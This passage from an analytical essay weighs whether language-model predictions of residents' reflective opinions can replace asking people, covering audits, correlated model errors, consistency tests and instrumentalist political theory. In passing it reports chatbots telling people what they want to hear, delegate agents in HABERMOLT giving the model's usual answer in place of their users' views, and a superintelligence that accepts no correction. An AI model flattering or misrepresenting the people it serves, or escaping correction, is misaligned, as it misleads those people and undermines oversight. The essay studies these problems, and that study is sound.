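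The researchers take the positive association as evidence that the models' influence was broadly desirable. It gives some reassurance, because we would not expect to find it if the chatbots had moved people in directions unrelated to what they conclude after balanced briefing and discussion. But the association concerns averages across proposals, so there could still be large differences on any one proposal, and it doesn't show that the two processes work in the same way.

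Conversations with a chatbot seem not to bring people's opinions closer together as deliberative polls do. In the polls, the standard deviation of participants' ratings fell by 0.13 points on average for the political questions. It rose by 0.11 after the chatbot conversations, though this rise was not clearly different from that in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. One explanation the researchers suggest is that chatbots are more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear.

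The standard can also go out of date. The researchers left out questions on immigration and several other issues because the relevant facts had changed within a few years of the polls, and they expect many of the 65 proposals to need new deliberative polls soon. A chatbot might move people towards conclusions that a panel reached in 2019 but would reject today.

Influence of this kind weakens the evidence a city gets from auditing its model by asking residents. Suppose there is an even chance that the model is good at predicting what residents would conclude independently. A good model has a 90% chance of matching the audit to within 3 points, and a bad one has a 20% chance. A match then raises the probability that the model is good from 50% to 82%. But if residents have been discussing the charge with the same model for months, even a bad model might match their answers 70% of the time,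 because some of those answers came from it. A match would then raise the probability only to 56%.

The most direct remedy is a randomly assigned comparison group that has not had the model's advice. The city could introduce its assistant in a randomly chosen half of its districts in January and in the other half in July, and survey both halves in June. If 69% favour the charge in the districts with the assistant and 58% in those without it, the assistant has probably raised support by about 11 points, and a prediction of 70% should get little credit for matching the first group. Residents who don't use chatbots would be a poor comparison group, since they are likely to differ from the rest in age, education and much else.

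Detecting a 5-point difference between the halves takes at least 1,530 respondents in each, and more if neighbours tend to think alike. The comparison will understate the effect if people talk to friends in the other half, or if residents of both halves already use commercial chatbots with similar views.

An 11-point difference could mean that the assistant had informed people rather than misled them. Ruth, for example, might have learned from it that night shifts are exempt. To judge whether the change is an improvement, the city could give a third random group a weekend of briefing and discussion run by people, without the assistant. If that group also moved from 58% to about 69%, it would seem more likely that the assistant had informed people. If the group stayed at 58%, the city would have reason to read some of the conversations with the assistant. The city could also survey residents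 before the assistant's launch to record opinion without its influence, but that record would be as vulnerable as the model to later changes of mind.

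## Checks that question no one

One premise of the argument for continuing to ask people is that a model's predictions can be checked only against the judgments of actual people. Someone who doubts this could point to other kinds of evidence: whether the model's predictions are consistent with each other, whether different models agree, whether the method would have predicted past moral change, and how the system works internally. If any of these could show that a model was accurate, an instrumentalist would have much less reason to keep asking Ruth and her neighbours.

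### Whether the predictions fit together

Suppose a model predicts that, on ideal reflection, 40% of the city's drivers, 50% of its non-drivers and 60% of all residents would favour the road charge. These figures can't all be right, because the share for all residents must lie between the shares for the two groups. At least one figure is wrong by 5 points or more. The city can work this out without surveying anyone, and the check applies to reflective verdicts themselves, which no survey can measure.

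Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, built similar tests for language models that simulate opinions. The models rated how harmful various claims could be to particular groups, on a six-point scale, while answering as men, as women or as the average person. The weaker consistency test checks whether the average person's rating of a claim lies between the men's and the women's. If men give a claim 2 and women give it 4, an average of 5 is impossible. The stronger test looks for a single weight q, such as a half, for which

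average = q × men + (1 − q) × women

holds for every claim on a topic. If there is no such weight, the answers can't all describe the same population.

The researchers ran these tests on six models, four divisive topics and four wordings of the prompt for the average person, 96 combinations in all. Only 12 passed the weaker test when at least 80% of claims had to satisfy it, and 19 passed the stronger one. More combinations passed the stronger test partly because the researchers required much stronger evidence before declaring a failure there.

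Another check compares the simulated gap between men and women with what informed people would expect. Men and women should agree about claims such as "A circle is round" and differ about claims related to abortion. None of the nine models tested met both expectations. GPT-4 showed almost no gap on either topic, while three versions of GPT-3.5 showed clear gaps on both. Some failures were minor. GPT-4.1, for example, showed the expected gap on abortion but failed because of a 0.12-point gap on the obvious claims. The newest model tested was GPT-5-mini, so current models may do better.

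Neumann and colleagues also compared ways of improving one version of GPT-3.5. The table shows how often each method passed.

| Method | Consistency, weaker test | Consistency, stronger test | Expected gaps | Gaps in a small survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt, first wording | 44% | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Persona prompt, second wording | 44% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
| Further training on people's ratings | 19% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
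| Prompt with random human examples | 56% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Prompt with the most similar human examples | 88% | 0% | 50% | 90% |

The version trained on people's ratings of 40 claims best reproduced the gaps between men and women, but did worst on the weaker consistency test. Consistency is therefore a poor guide to which version best matches people.

A model could also pass all these tests and still be badly wrong. In the earlier example of a city whose opinion had fallen since the model was built, the predictions were 15 points too high for drivers and non-drivers alike. They were still fully consistent with each other, and the gap between the groups was right, because adding the same error to every group changes neither. Yudkowsky's spread, muddle and distance have a similar limit, since the model under test computes them.

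Neumann and colleagues claim only that a simulation that passes their tests may be worth the expense of a large comparison with people, while one that fails repeatedly probably isn't. That seems right, and screening simulations this way could save a city a lot of money.

The expectations come from people. The researchers chose their topics with the help of a large American election survey, and old surveys are good enough for gaps that rarely change. But in 2021 many experts would probably have expected very liberal Americans to oppose involvement in a foreign war, so a model that made the same outdated prediction about Ukraine would have passed the check. An earlier version of the work, by Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), also tested whether updates to GPT-3.5 changed its answers. Simulated men's ratings of claims about Black Americans moved by about 2 points between two versions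 released five months apart. The researchers note that without regular samples of human opinion, it is hard to tell whether such a shift reflects a change in public opinion or only a change in the model.

### How two imperfect tests can check each other

A council with two models might be reassured if the models agreed. Medicine has a rigorous version of this idea, because doctors often must evaluate a test for a disease without a perfect test to compare it with. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests from their results alone. In their example, people in two places each took two skin tests for tuberculosis, Mantoux and Tine.

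| | Both positive | Mantoux only | Tine only | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

There are six unknowns: the share of people with tuberculosis in each place, and the rates of false positives and false negatives for each test. Each row supplies three observed quantities, since the fourth follows from the total, so there are six of those too. Write θ for the share of people in one place who have the disease, α₁ and α₂ for the tests' false-positive rates, and β₁ and β₂ for their false-negative rates. The share of people who test positive twice is then

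θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂.

The first term covers people with tuberculosis whom both tests catch, and the second covers healthy people whom both tests wrongly flag. Similar equations for the other results in both places let us solve for all six unknowns. The solution puts tuberculosis at 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, with the Mantoux test missing 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. These miss rates are very close to those the sanatorium study reported for 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proven by bacterial culture, which were 3.0% and 3.3%.

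Solving these equations doesn't require observing the truth. Two models could therefore take the place of the skin tests, and each resident's reflective verdict could take the place of the disease. With predictions for two districts where support differs, the city could estimate how often each model is wrong about reflective verdicts. In theory, this is better than an audit, which can check predictions only against considered judgments.

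*Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a study of tests on animals, sets out the three assumptions the method needs. The disease must be more common in one population than the other, the tests must work equally well in both, and their errors must be independent. Independence means that if we knew an animal's true status, one test's result wouldn't help us predict the other's. This lets us multiply the two error rates in the equation. Hui and Walter thought independence was a reasonable assumption for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

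Suppose two models each get 20% of yes-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions, because both are right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree. The last column of the next table shows the error rate someone would infer from the agreement by assuming that errors were independent, equally common in both models and below 50%.

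| Correlation between errors | Models agree | Agreed answers that are wrong | Inferred error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 6% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 11% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 14% | 9% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 0% |

The true error rate is 20% in every row, but the models appear more accurate when they share more errors. The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which the tests are usually wrong. Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. That assumption is safe for an established skin test, but less safe for a model that predicts verdicts nobody has observed.

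With six unknowns and six observed quantities, no information is left to test independence. Adding more tests provides only limited help. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated hundreds of thousands of data sets with four tests, two of which shared errors. A standard diagnostic identified the right pair only 12.1% of the time and wrongly flagged the other pair 64.9% of the time. Assuming independence typically made the two dependent tests look about 9 points better at detecting the disease than they were.

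Statisticians can allow for shared errors if they have some idea where to expect them. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend doing so even in doubtful cases, because it reduces precision only slightly. Their simulations allow dependence among four blood tests but treat a bacterial culture, which works differently, as independent of them. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, discusses another remedy, which is to establish the true status of some patients with a much better test. No such test exists for anyone's reflective verdicts.

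Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without assumptions about how models' errors depend on one another, the true share of "yes" could be anywhere from 0 to 100% given the models' answers alone, however many models or prompts are used. This is because any pattern of answers could have come from models whose answers had nothing to do with the truth.

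Outside evidence about a model's accuracy narrows the range of possible true shares. Suppose a model predicts yes for 70% of residents, and earlier checks showed that it correctly identifies at least 90% of supporters and at least 85% of opponents. Then the true share of supporters is between (0.70 + 0.85 − 1)/0.85 ≈ 65% and 0.70/0.90 ≈ 78%. The earlier checks require people whose actual positions are known. If the city learns those positions from a deliberative poll, the range applies to considered judgments.

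### How many errors models share

Language models learn from much of the same text, so we should expect them to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions with known answers. When two models in a set of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but give less independent evidence when they agree.

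Newer measurements have found the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. With k models and an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

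k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which gives 2.2 for these nine. A thousand models with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves that such a ceiling exists whenever errors stay positively correlated in this way.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) detected some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the method misses the error because their answers don't contradict each other. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the method caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the data set. Training a model to avoid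 contradictions would make this check less useful, because almost all of the model's remaining errors would be consistent.

In the same study, choosing models from different families helped only a little. With one common method of reading models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation between two models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

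All these measurements come from questions whose answers researchers already had. Predictions of public opinion might share fewer errors, but the Shin-Kori replays are not encouraging, since all six models ended with the same wrong majority. Agreement between the regression and the deliberative poll that Sturgis compared was better evidence, because the two methods tend to go wrong for different reasons, but the deliberative poll involved asking people.

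Measuring how many errors models share about people's opinions requires knowing what people think. Answers people gave earlier can be enough if the models and the kind of question stay the same, but they can't show whether people have recently changed their minds. If the models' training data all end before an event, the models will tend to miss its effects together.

### Predicting past moral change

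Researchers can use historical texts to test predictions over centuries. A model trained only on texts written by 1800 could try to predict what people would think in 1900, and researchers could check its predictions against texts from that time. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues built a similar test, *ProgressGym* (2024), from texts written between 1221 and 2022. For each of nine centuries, they trained language models on that century's texts to represent its people. They then summarized each model's values in 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions on topics such as deception, loyalty and the origin of the universe.

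In the prediction task, an algorithm learns which answers the stand-ins prefer, one century at a time, and trains its own model. The model scores higher when its values are closer to those of later centuries. Some algorithms adopt the current century's preferences, while others extend the trend. If one century rejected an answer (−1) and the next preferred it (+1), extending the trend in a straight line gives +3 for the century after, so an algorithm of the second kind trains on that example three times.

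With one training method, adopting the current century's values scored 31.7 out of 45, extending the trend in a straight line scored 31.3, and extending it along a curve scored 30.1. With another training method, the best version of the curve scored 29.5, and the best version that made no forecast scored 23.3. But some training runs damaged the models so badly that they stopped giving usable answers, so part of this difference may come from stability rather than better forecasting. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. On some measures the stand-ins' values hardly differed between centuries, so a score of 31.7 doesn't mean that the algorithm predicted 70% of moral change.

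A greater difficulty is that every stand-in began as Llama 3, a model already trained on modern text, so even the sixteenth-century stand-in was trained on text about the abolition of slavery before any sixteenth-century books. The researchers acknowledge that the stand-ins have a limited ability to reflect historical values. Since no one from those centuries answered the questions, the test compares one model's answers with another's.

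Training a model only on text from before 1800 and comparing its forecasts with what people wrote later would be a much better test. The texts would need careful dating, because an editor's modern introduction to an old book could reveal what came later. Success would be real evidence that the model does more than reproduce the prejudices of its time. But there is only one history to test on, and its changes are connected. If a model predicted ten changes correctly, the chance of doing so by guessing would be 1 in 1,024 if the changes were unrelated. If all ten followed from a single trend towards equal rights, the model might have needed only one lucky guess.

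Moral change is also different from reflection. Suppose half of Ruth's city is over 50, and 30% of them favour the road charge, compared with 60% of younger residents. If nobody ever changes their mind and each new generation resembles today's younger half, support will eventually rise from 45% to 60%. A model could predict this correctly without any information about how reflection affects opinion. War, migration and propaganda can change a society's values too. By design, *ProgressGym* includes no assumption about which direction is better, so it would reward an accurate prediction of moral decline.

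To separate the two, researchers would need records of individuals who changed their minds and evidence of why, perhaps from letters or from debates with votes before and after. These would still be real people's answers, but old ones. History is therefore the best candidate for testing a general method without current answers. A method that passes this check could still be wrong in its latest prediction about the road charge, since the residents may be responding to something with no precedent in the record. Qiu and colleagues raise the related problem that extending past trends may not predict entirely new moral ideas.

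### Trusting how the system works

We trust a calculator to multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, because we know how it works. Perhaps a city could trust a model's prediction of Ruth's reflective verdict if it knew how the model worked. Today's language models are poor candidates because they learn to produce the kind of text people write, and the Shin-Kori controls suggest that even when they appear to deliberate, most of their changes of position don't come from the discussion.

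So far, checks that examine a model's internal activity have still needed known answers. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from this activity whether a claim was true. The probes were more accurate than the model's written answers, but probes on different models made errors that were at least as correlated as the errors in the written answers. To train the probes, the researchers also needed claims they already knew to be true or false. A probe for what people would conclude after discussion would likewise need examples of what people had concluded.

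A much better candidate would be an emulation, a computer simulation of Ruth's brain detailed enough to think as she does. If it ran a hundred times faster than she does, the city could give it fifty years of study and conversation in six months, then ask about the road charge. Nobody can build one now, but a faithful emulation could show where much longer reflection leads, which no audit can do. Researchers could then learn something about the gap between considered judgments and reflective verdicts, at least for verdicts that a human mind could reach.

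Someone would first have to show that the emulation was faithful. Engineers could compare its simulated neurons with recordings from real ones, but they would also need to know which details of the brain matter to judgment. The obvious way to find out is to ask Ruth and the emulation the same questions. People change some of their answers within two weeks, so even a perfect copy would not match her every time, and small faults would be hard to detect.

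A small fault in the copying process could matter a great deal over fifty years. Suppose it wrongly changes one in every thousand of the emulation's settled opinions each simulated week. After a month, about 2 opinions out of 500 would be wrong, too few to distinguish from Ruth's own inconsistency. After fifty years, if nothing reversed the changes, about 93% would be wrong. Waiting fifty years to compare the emulation with the real Ruth wouldn't show whether a fault had caused their differences, because she would have lived through different things.

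Once engineers had validated the process on a thousand volunteers, the city might reasonably trust a new emulation without questioning the person it came from. The volunteers would have to answer at about the time of their scans, but the city wouldn't need new answers for every question. It would need up-to-date scans, though. A scan of Ruth from five years ago predates her daughter's asthma, and telling the emulation about the asthma may not have the same effect as living with it.

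It is also unclear whether running an emulation would avoid asking anyone. If the emulation has experiences and forms its own judgments, the city would in effect be putting a copy of Ruth through a very long deliberative poll. The check would still depend on a person's judgment, as the premise requires, and the city would have to consider whether that person had agreed to spend fifty years deliberating about a road charge. If the emulation only calculates what Ruth would say and is not itself a person, the city could check a prediction without questioning anyone at the time. Its confidence would then depend on how well earlier emulations had matched the people they were copied from.

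## Whether someone who values only outcomes has reason to keep asking people

Every way of checking a model without collecting new answers either relies on people's answers at some stage or can miss large errors, so someone who values only outcomes has a reason to ask some people questions. That reason alone doesn't settle how many people a city should ask, how often, or whether it has to do what they want.

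### What instrumentalists hold

Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, describes instrumentalism as the view that a society should have whichever available political system would bring about the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. The view leaves open which consequences are good, so one instrumentalist might care about happiness and another about how far people live as equals. Someone who wants policy to match residents' reflective verdicts can also be an instrumentalist, provided they care only about the match and not about who helps to produce it.

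One argument for the view starts from the fact that political power is power over other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, Arneson has argued that only the interests or rights of the people subject to that power can justify it, so the quality of the resulting decisions must justify any way of distributing it. In 2007 Steven Wall argued that the other values people usually cite don't justify democracy, which leaves only its results. Ahlstrom-Vij, who proposed modelled democracy, also defends instrumentalism and wants people to "stop fetishizing democracy".

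Arneson illustrates the view with five strangers roped together high on a mountain, three of them experienced mountaineers and two who have never climbed. The novices want an equal vote on the route. Arneson thinks they have no right to one, because their votes would lead to worse decisions and endanger the others. That seems right about the route, but the mountaineers should still ask the novices whether they can feel their fingers. Arneson accepts a similar point about politics, that people who know less overall may know something crucial to a good decision. An instrumentalist can therefore want people's information without wanting them to vote.

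Lechterman argues in *The Perfect Politician* that a consistent instrumentalist would have a moral obligation to hand political decisions to an AI system if it could govern better than people and engineers had overcome problems such as bias and hacking. But someone would have to check whether engineers had overcome those problems. If governing well includes doing what people would want on reflection, some of the evidence has to come from people.

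### How far the argument for checking goes

The argument that anyone relying on a model must keep going back to the public could support any of four conclusions, from weakest to strongest:

1. Someone must sometimes ask some of the people affected.
2. Someone must repeatedly ask a random sample of them.
3. The people who answer must have real power, such as the power to stop a policy.
4. Everyone must have a vote.

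The argument clearly supports asking occasionally. Because people change their minds and a model can be confidently wrong, it also supports repeated random sampling.

But a check needs only people's answers, so the argument by itself supports surveys, not democracy. The city can phone 1,000 random residents and compare their answers with the prediction without giving them any power over the decision. It learns just as much this way unless having power would change their answers.

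Asking everyone would add little to the check, because a random sample of 1,000 people is already accurate to within about 3 percentage points, and a model's predictions can improve on that accuracy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports such an improvement in data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election.

The same data suggest that elections are a poor way to check a model. Volunteers chose between pairs of policies drawn from 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. Models trained on these choices predicted further choices better than a rule that assumed people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their own side, so a vote for a candidate is only a rough guide to what the voter thinks about any one policy. If Ruth's city elects a mayor every four years, the result is weak evidence of whether the model is right about the road charge. The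 people who turn out are also not a random sample.

One argument for asking everyone is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, which concerns decisions with a correct answer. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, votes sincerely and makes errors unrelated to other people's, then adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. If each voter has a 51% chance of being right, a majority of about 1,000 voters is right 74% of the time, and a majority of 100,000 almost always is. Adding voters soon matters much less as each voter becomes more accurate. At 55%, a majority of 1,000 is already right 99.9% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists serious doubts about the theorem's assumptions. Voters persuade one another and share ideological biases, and if most of them share a mistake, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

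### Problems that no survey asks about

A sample might still miss things that matter. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that people in power tend to overlook the interests of people without power, and that even when they consider those interests, they see them differently from the people concerned. For example, he doubted that members of the British Parliament ever looked at a question such as strikes as a worker would.

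Dewey (1927) compared government to shoemaking in *The Public and Its Problems*. The wearer knows best where the shoe pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of his argument, experts need the public to correct their biases and tell them where the problems are.

Jürgen Habermas went further and held that a law is legitimate only if it can win the assent of all citizens in a legally established process of discussion. A simulated discussion would not count, however accurate it was. Critics object that no law is likely to win everyone's assent in a diverse society. An instrumentalist doesn't need Habermas's principle but can use one of his reasons for real participation, which is that people distort one another's interests when they only imagine them.

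All three wrote about people who misunderstand other people, and a model might do better. It has no financial interest in keeping wages down, and its training data may include hundreds of nurses' accounts of their shifts. But a model can also lack information, which was Dewey's worry. If nobody has asked about a problem or written about it, the model may have no data from which to predict it.

Suppose 50 of the city's 100,000 residents drive to dialysis three times a week and would have to pay the charge each time. Nobody designing the scheme has thought of them. A random sample of 1,000 residents has a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and one person's answer changes the total by a tenth of a percentage point. The city would learn about the problem only if the interviewer asked that person why they objected and someone read the reply.

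The city could survey all 50 of these patients if it knew about them, but it can't survey a group that nobody has thought of. It would help more to let any resident report a problem with the prediction and to require someone to reply, because only one of the 50 would then have to speak up. A vote for everyone would hardly help, since 50 votes are 0.05% of the total and a ballot paper has no space for explanations.

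The arithmetic about small groups is as reliable as the theory of sampling. It is less certain how often inviting people to speak up reveals problems important enough to justify the effort of listening to everyone else. The best-known evidence is Amartya Sen's observation that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. This fits Dewey's argument, since newspapers can report hunger that officials have missed. But Sen's explanation also relies on voters' power, since elections give politicians a reason to respond to these reports.

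### Who controls the audit

A survey can correct a model only if the people in charge want to know whether it is wrong, and a mayor who has spent years promoting the model may not. Suppose true support for the charge is 50%, the model predicts 55%, and the mayor's office will call the model accurate if a survey of 400 people comes within 3 points of the prediction. One survey would come that close about 21% of the time. If the office runs ten surveys and publishes only the one closest to the prediction, it can call the model accurate 91% of the time without altering any answers.

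Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, propose rules that would prevent this. Under these rules, whoever commissions a simulation would not control its validation. The official record would name the people responsible for each important choice, such as which scenarios to run, and people affected by the policy would have a formal way to contest the results. Luo and colleagues don't test these rules, but the example of the ten surveys is a strong argument for independent validation.

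Luo and colleagues also want affected communities to take part at every stage. Before developers build a simulation, these communities would help choose its scenarios, its assumptions and the outcomes it measures. They would then help validate it, and would receive the results in plain language before anyone based a recommendation on them. Luo and colleagues argue for this partly because people have standing to shape decisions about their own lives, which gives someone who values only outcomes no reason to agree. But they also argue that people can recognize errors about their own lives that technical reviewers miss. Old records can't always replace people's input, because records about a marginalized group may reflect past discrimination against it.

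Luo and colleagues count any difference between a model's output and what a community reports as a failure of the model. This is reasonable if the model predicts how many dialysis patients will miss appointments, but it is too strict if the model predicts what the patients would conclude on ideal reflection, because that prediction could be right even if they now disagree with it. The residents who volunteer to help with validation may also differ from the others, so the city would still need a random sample.

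These arguments support giving someone other than the mayor, such as a court, a statistics office or a panel of residents, real power over the audit. That body would have to choose the questions, publish every result and suspend the model after a bad one. Arneson mentions a proposal by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero that would go further and give randomly chosen citizens power over policy itself. They would have time and resources to study an issue before deciding it by majority vote, and nobody outside the sample would have a vote. A panel that could stop a policy would also face the Last Judge's problem of telling a bad prediction from a good one that only looks shocking.

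Some historical evidence suggests that information without power changes little. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites research showing that Black Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. Pollsters could have asked them what they wanted before then, but many officials had little reason to act on the answers. One case can't separate the effect of the vote from everything else that changed in those years, but it is better evidence that power matters than any experiment with surveys could easily provide.

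Whether power has to mean equal votes for everyone is a separate question. Mill thought that people without power would be overlooked, but he still wanted to give extra votes to the better educated. An instrumentalist's best argument for equal votes may be that a rich company can bribe 12 panel members more easily than it can win over 50,000 voters. Arneson suggests that giving everyone the vote might also encourage public spirit and cooperation, so that people end up with better lives even if experts would have written better laws. But he cites the philosopher Jason Brennan's view that studies of actual democracies have not confirmed Mill's similar hopes. Neither argument depends on whether a city uses a model or needs to check its predictions.

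### Whether people answer better when their answers count

If power changes what people say, a survey without consequences may measure the wrong thing. The economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that respondents have a reason to choose their answers carefully only if they care about the result and think their answers might affect it. Otherwise they have no reason to prefer one answer to another, so economic theory doesn't predict what they will say.

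Their argument is mainly theoretical, and it doesn't imply that consequences always make people honest. Suppose the city asks Ruth for a yes or no on a $5 charge and will follow the majority. She does best by giving her real preference. If the city instead asks for the highest charge she would accept and plans to use the average, she has a reason to name less than her true limit, and giving her answer more influence makes it less truthful.

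Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni argued in 2009 that people are more likely to vote for what they think is ethical, and less likely to vote for their own interests, when their vote has little chance of deciding the result. Their laboratory elections were consistent with this. Ruth might therefore support the road charge in a city-wide vote, for the sake of children with asthma, but oppose it if she alone could decide. It isn't obvious which answer is closer to her reflective verdict. If the ethical answer is closer, a vote that is unlikely to decide the result is the better measure.

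People may also think harder when they have more influence. Thomas Hobbes complained that citizens of a democracy feel little responsibility for its laws because no one person makes much difference. If everyone else is equally likely to vote either way, Ruth has about a 1 in 400 chance of breaking a tie among 100,000 voters, but about a 1 in 40 chance on a panel of 1,000. Both chances are much smaller when one side is clearly ahead. If influence makes people think harder, a small panel with binding power should do better than a vote open to everyone.

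A city could test this by telling a random half of its participants that the council will follow their majority, and telling the other half that the council will only read their report. If the half with power learned more about the scheme and gave steadier answers a month later, the city would have a good reason to give its panels power. Until someone runs such tests, this argument is the least secure of those for going beyond surveys.

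### Letting people correct their own representative

Another possibility is to give each person power over the model that represents them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes and writes opinions for discussions that the user may not know about at the time. The agents also propose joint statements and rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written. A weekly email shows them the recent action that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

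Of 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 had ever revised one. There are signs that the agents' opinions needed revising more often than that. Opinions written from an agent's notes alone were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649, where 1 is the maximum). In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase, although almost all of them had substantial notes on their users. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

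The comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and those interviewees may already have had more varied views. But it suggests that some agents gave the model's usual answer instead of their user's, and that most users didn't notice or didn't mind.

The site could estimate how often it misrepresents users by asking a random sample of them. Suppose it showed 60 random users one randomly chosen opinion it had attributed to them, and 15 replied that it was wrong. The true share of misrepresentations would then probably be between 14% and 36%. Counting voluntary corrections can't produce this estimate, because users who never look and users who are satisfied both leave the opinion unchanged. The weekly email can't either, since a model chooses what to include. Voluntary corrections are more useful for rare problems like the dialysis patients', which a random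 sample would probably miss.

Low and colleagues point out that a correction also doesn't show whether the agent was wrong from the start or the user changed their mind, perhaps after reading the winning statement. They suggest asking users which it was. A correction affects only what the agent writes in future, so similar opinions it has already submitted stay in place unless the user finds and changes them one by one. An agent that takes part in more discussions saves its user more time, but leaves more to correct if it is wrong.

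### What another audit is worth

For an instrumentalist, the argument for checking goes too far in concluding that people who rely on a model *must* keep asking, because asking takes money and time that could do good elsewhere. Asking is worthwhile only if the answers might lead the city to do something better, and the improvement would do more good than using the money and time elsewhere.

Some prediction errors don't change what the city does. Jarrett and colleagues define a good digital representative as one that leads to the same expected outcomes as the person would, even if it doesn't copy everything the person would say. If the model predicts 62% support for the road charge and the true figure is 55%, a council that follows the majority introduces the charge either way. If the true figure were 48%, the same prediction would lead the council to introduce a charge without majority support.

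Suppose the city has just confirmed that its model is accurate enough to make the right decisions. Each year there is a 2% chance that opinion shifts unnoticed and the model starts to produce bad decisions, which continue until someone audits it. The chance that it has gone wrong within 20 years is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

Since the shift could come early or late, the city can expect to spend 3.7 of the 20 years relying on a wrong model. Suppose each of those years costs it $1 million, and an audit with briefing and discussion costs $100,000. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that shifts happen at the start of a year, audits take place at the end, and an audit always finds the problem and lets the city fix it.

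| How often the city audits | Expected years with a wrong model | Expected loss | Cost of audits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 0.40 | $0.40m | $2.00m | $2.40m |
| Every 2 years | 0.60 | $0.60m | $1.00m | $1.60m |
| Every 4 years | 0.98 | $0.98m | $0.50m | $1.48m |
| Every 10 years | 2.07 | $2.07m | $0.20m | $2.27m |
| Never | 3.71 | $3.71m | $0 | $3.71m |

Never auditing is the most expensive choice, but auditing every year costs almost a million dollars more than auditing every four years. There is a simple rule for the best interval. Write C for the cost of an audit, p for the yearly chance of a shift and L for the yearly loss from a wrong model. With an audit every k years, the city pays C/k a year for audits. A shift goes unnoticed for about half the interval on average, so it also loses about pLk/2 a year. The total is smallest when

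k = √(2C / pL),

which is about 3.2 years here. For a telephone survey of 760 people at $5 each, the same rule gives about seven months. The survey measures only stated views, but the city could use it as an early warning and hold the expensive event when the answers change.

The formula also shows when to ask people less, or not at all. If a wrong model cost the city only $50,000 a year, the most useful single audit, halfway through the 20 years, would save an expected $82,000 but cost $100,000. The city should then drop the audits that include briefing and discussion, though the telephone survey would still be worth its $3,800. If a wrong model cost $1 million a year, even one audit with briefing and discussion would not be worthwhile if the yearly chance of a shift were below about 0.1%.

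A rational instrumentalist would also stop asking people if their answers couldn't change anything, perhaps because the council had already decided to keep the charge whatever they said. If nobody can reverse a decision, such as launching a superintelligence that accepts no further correction, asking is useful only before the decision is made.

Another reason to stop asking people would be strong evidence that the model comes closer to their reflective verdicts than their own considered judgments do, but nobody has yet found a convincing way to get that evidence. The sums in the table are based on the assumption that matching considered judgments leads to good decisions.

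The city also needs evidence for the 2% figure. Twenty yearly audits that found no shift would show only that the yearly chance was at most 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that it was at most 2%, the city would need about 150 such audits. It could get them by pooling ten years of results from 15 similar cities, if shifts in one city were independent of shifts in the others. With that record, it might reasonably ask people much less often, or stop asking them about low-stakes questions. The record would no longer be a good guide if a war changed opinion in all 15 cities at once, or if residents began asking the model what to think about the charge.
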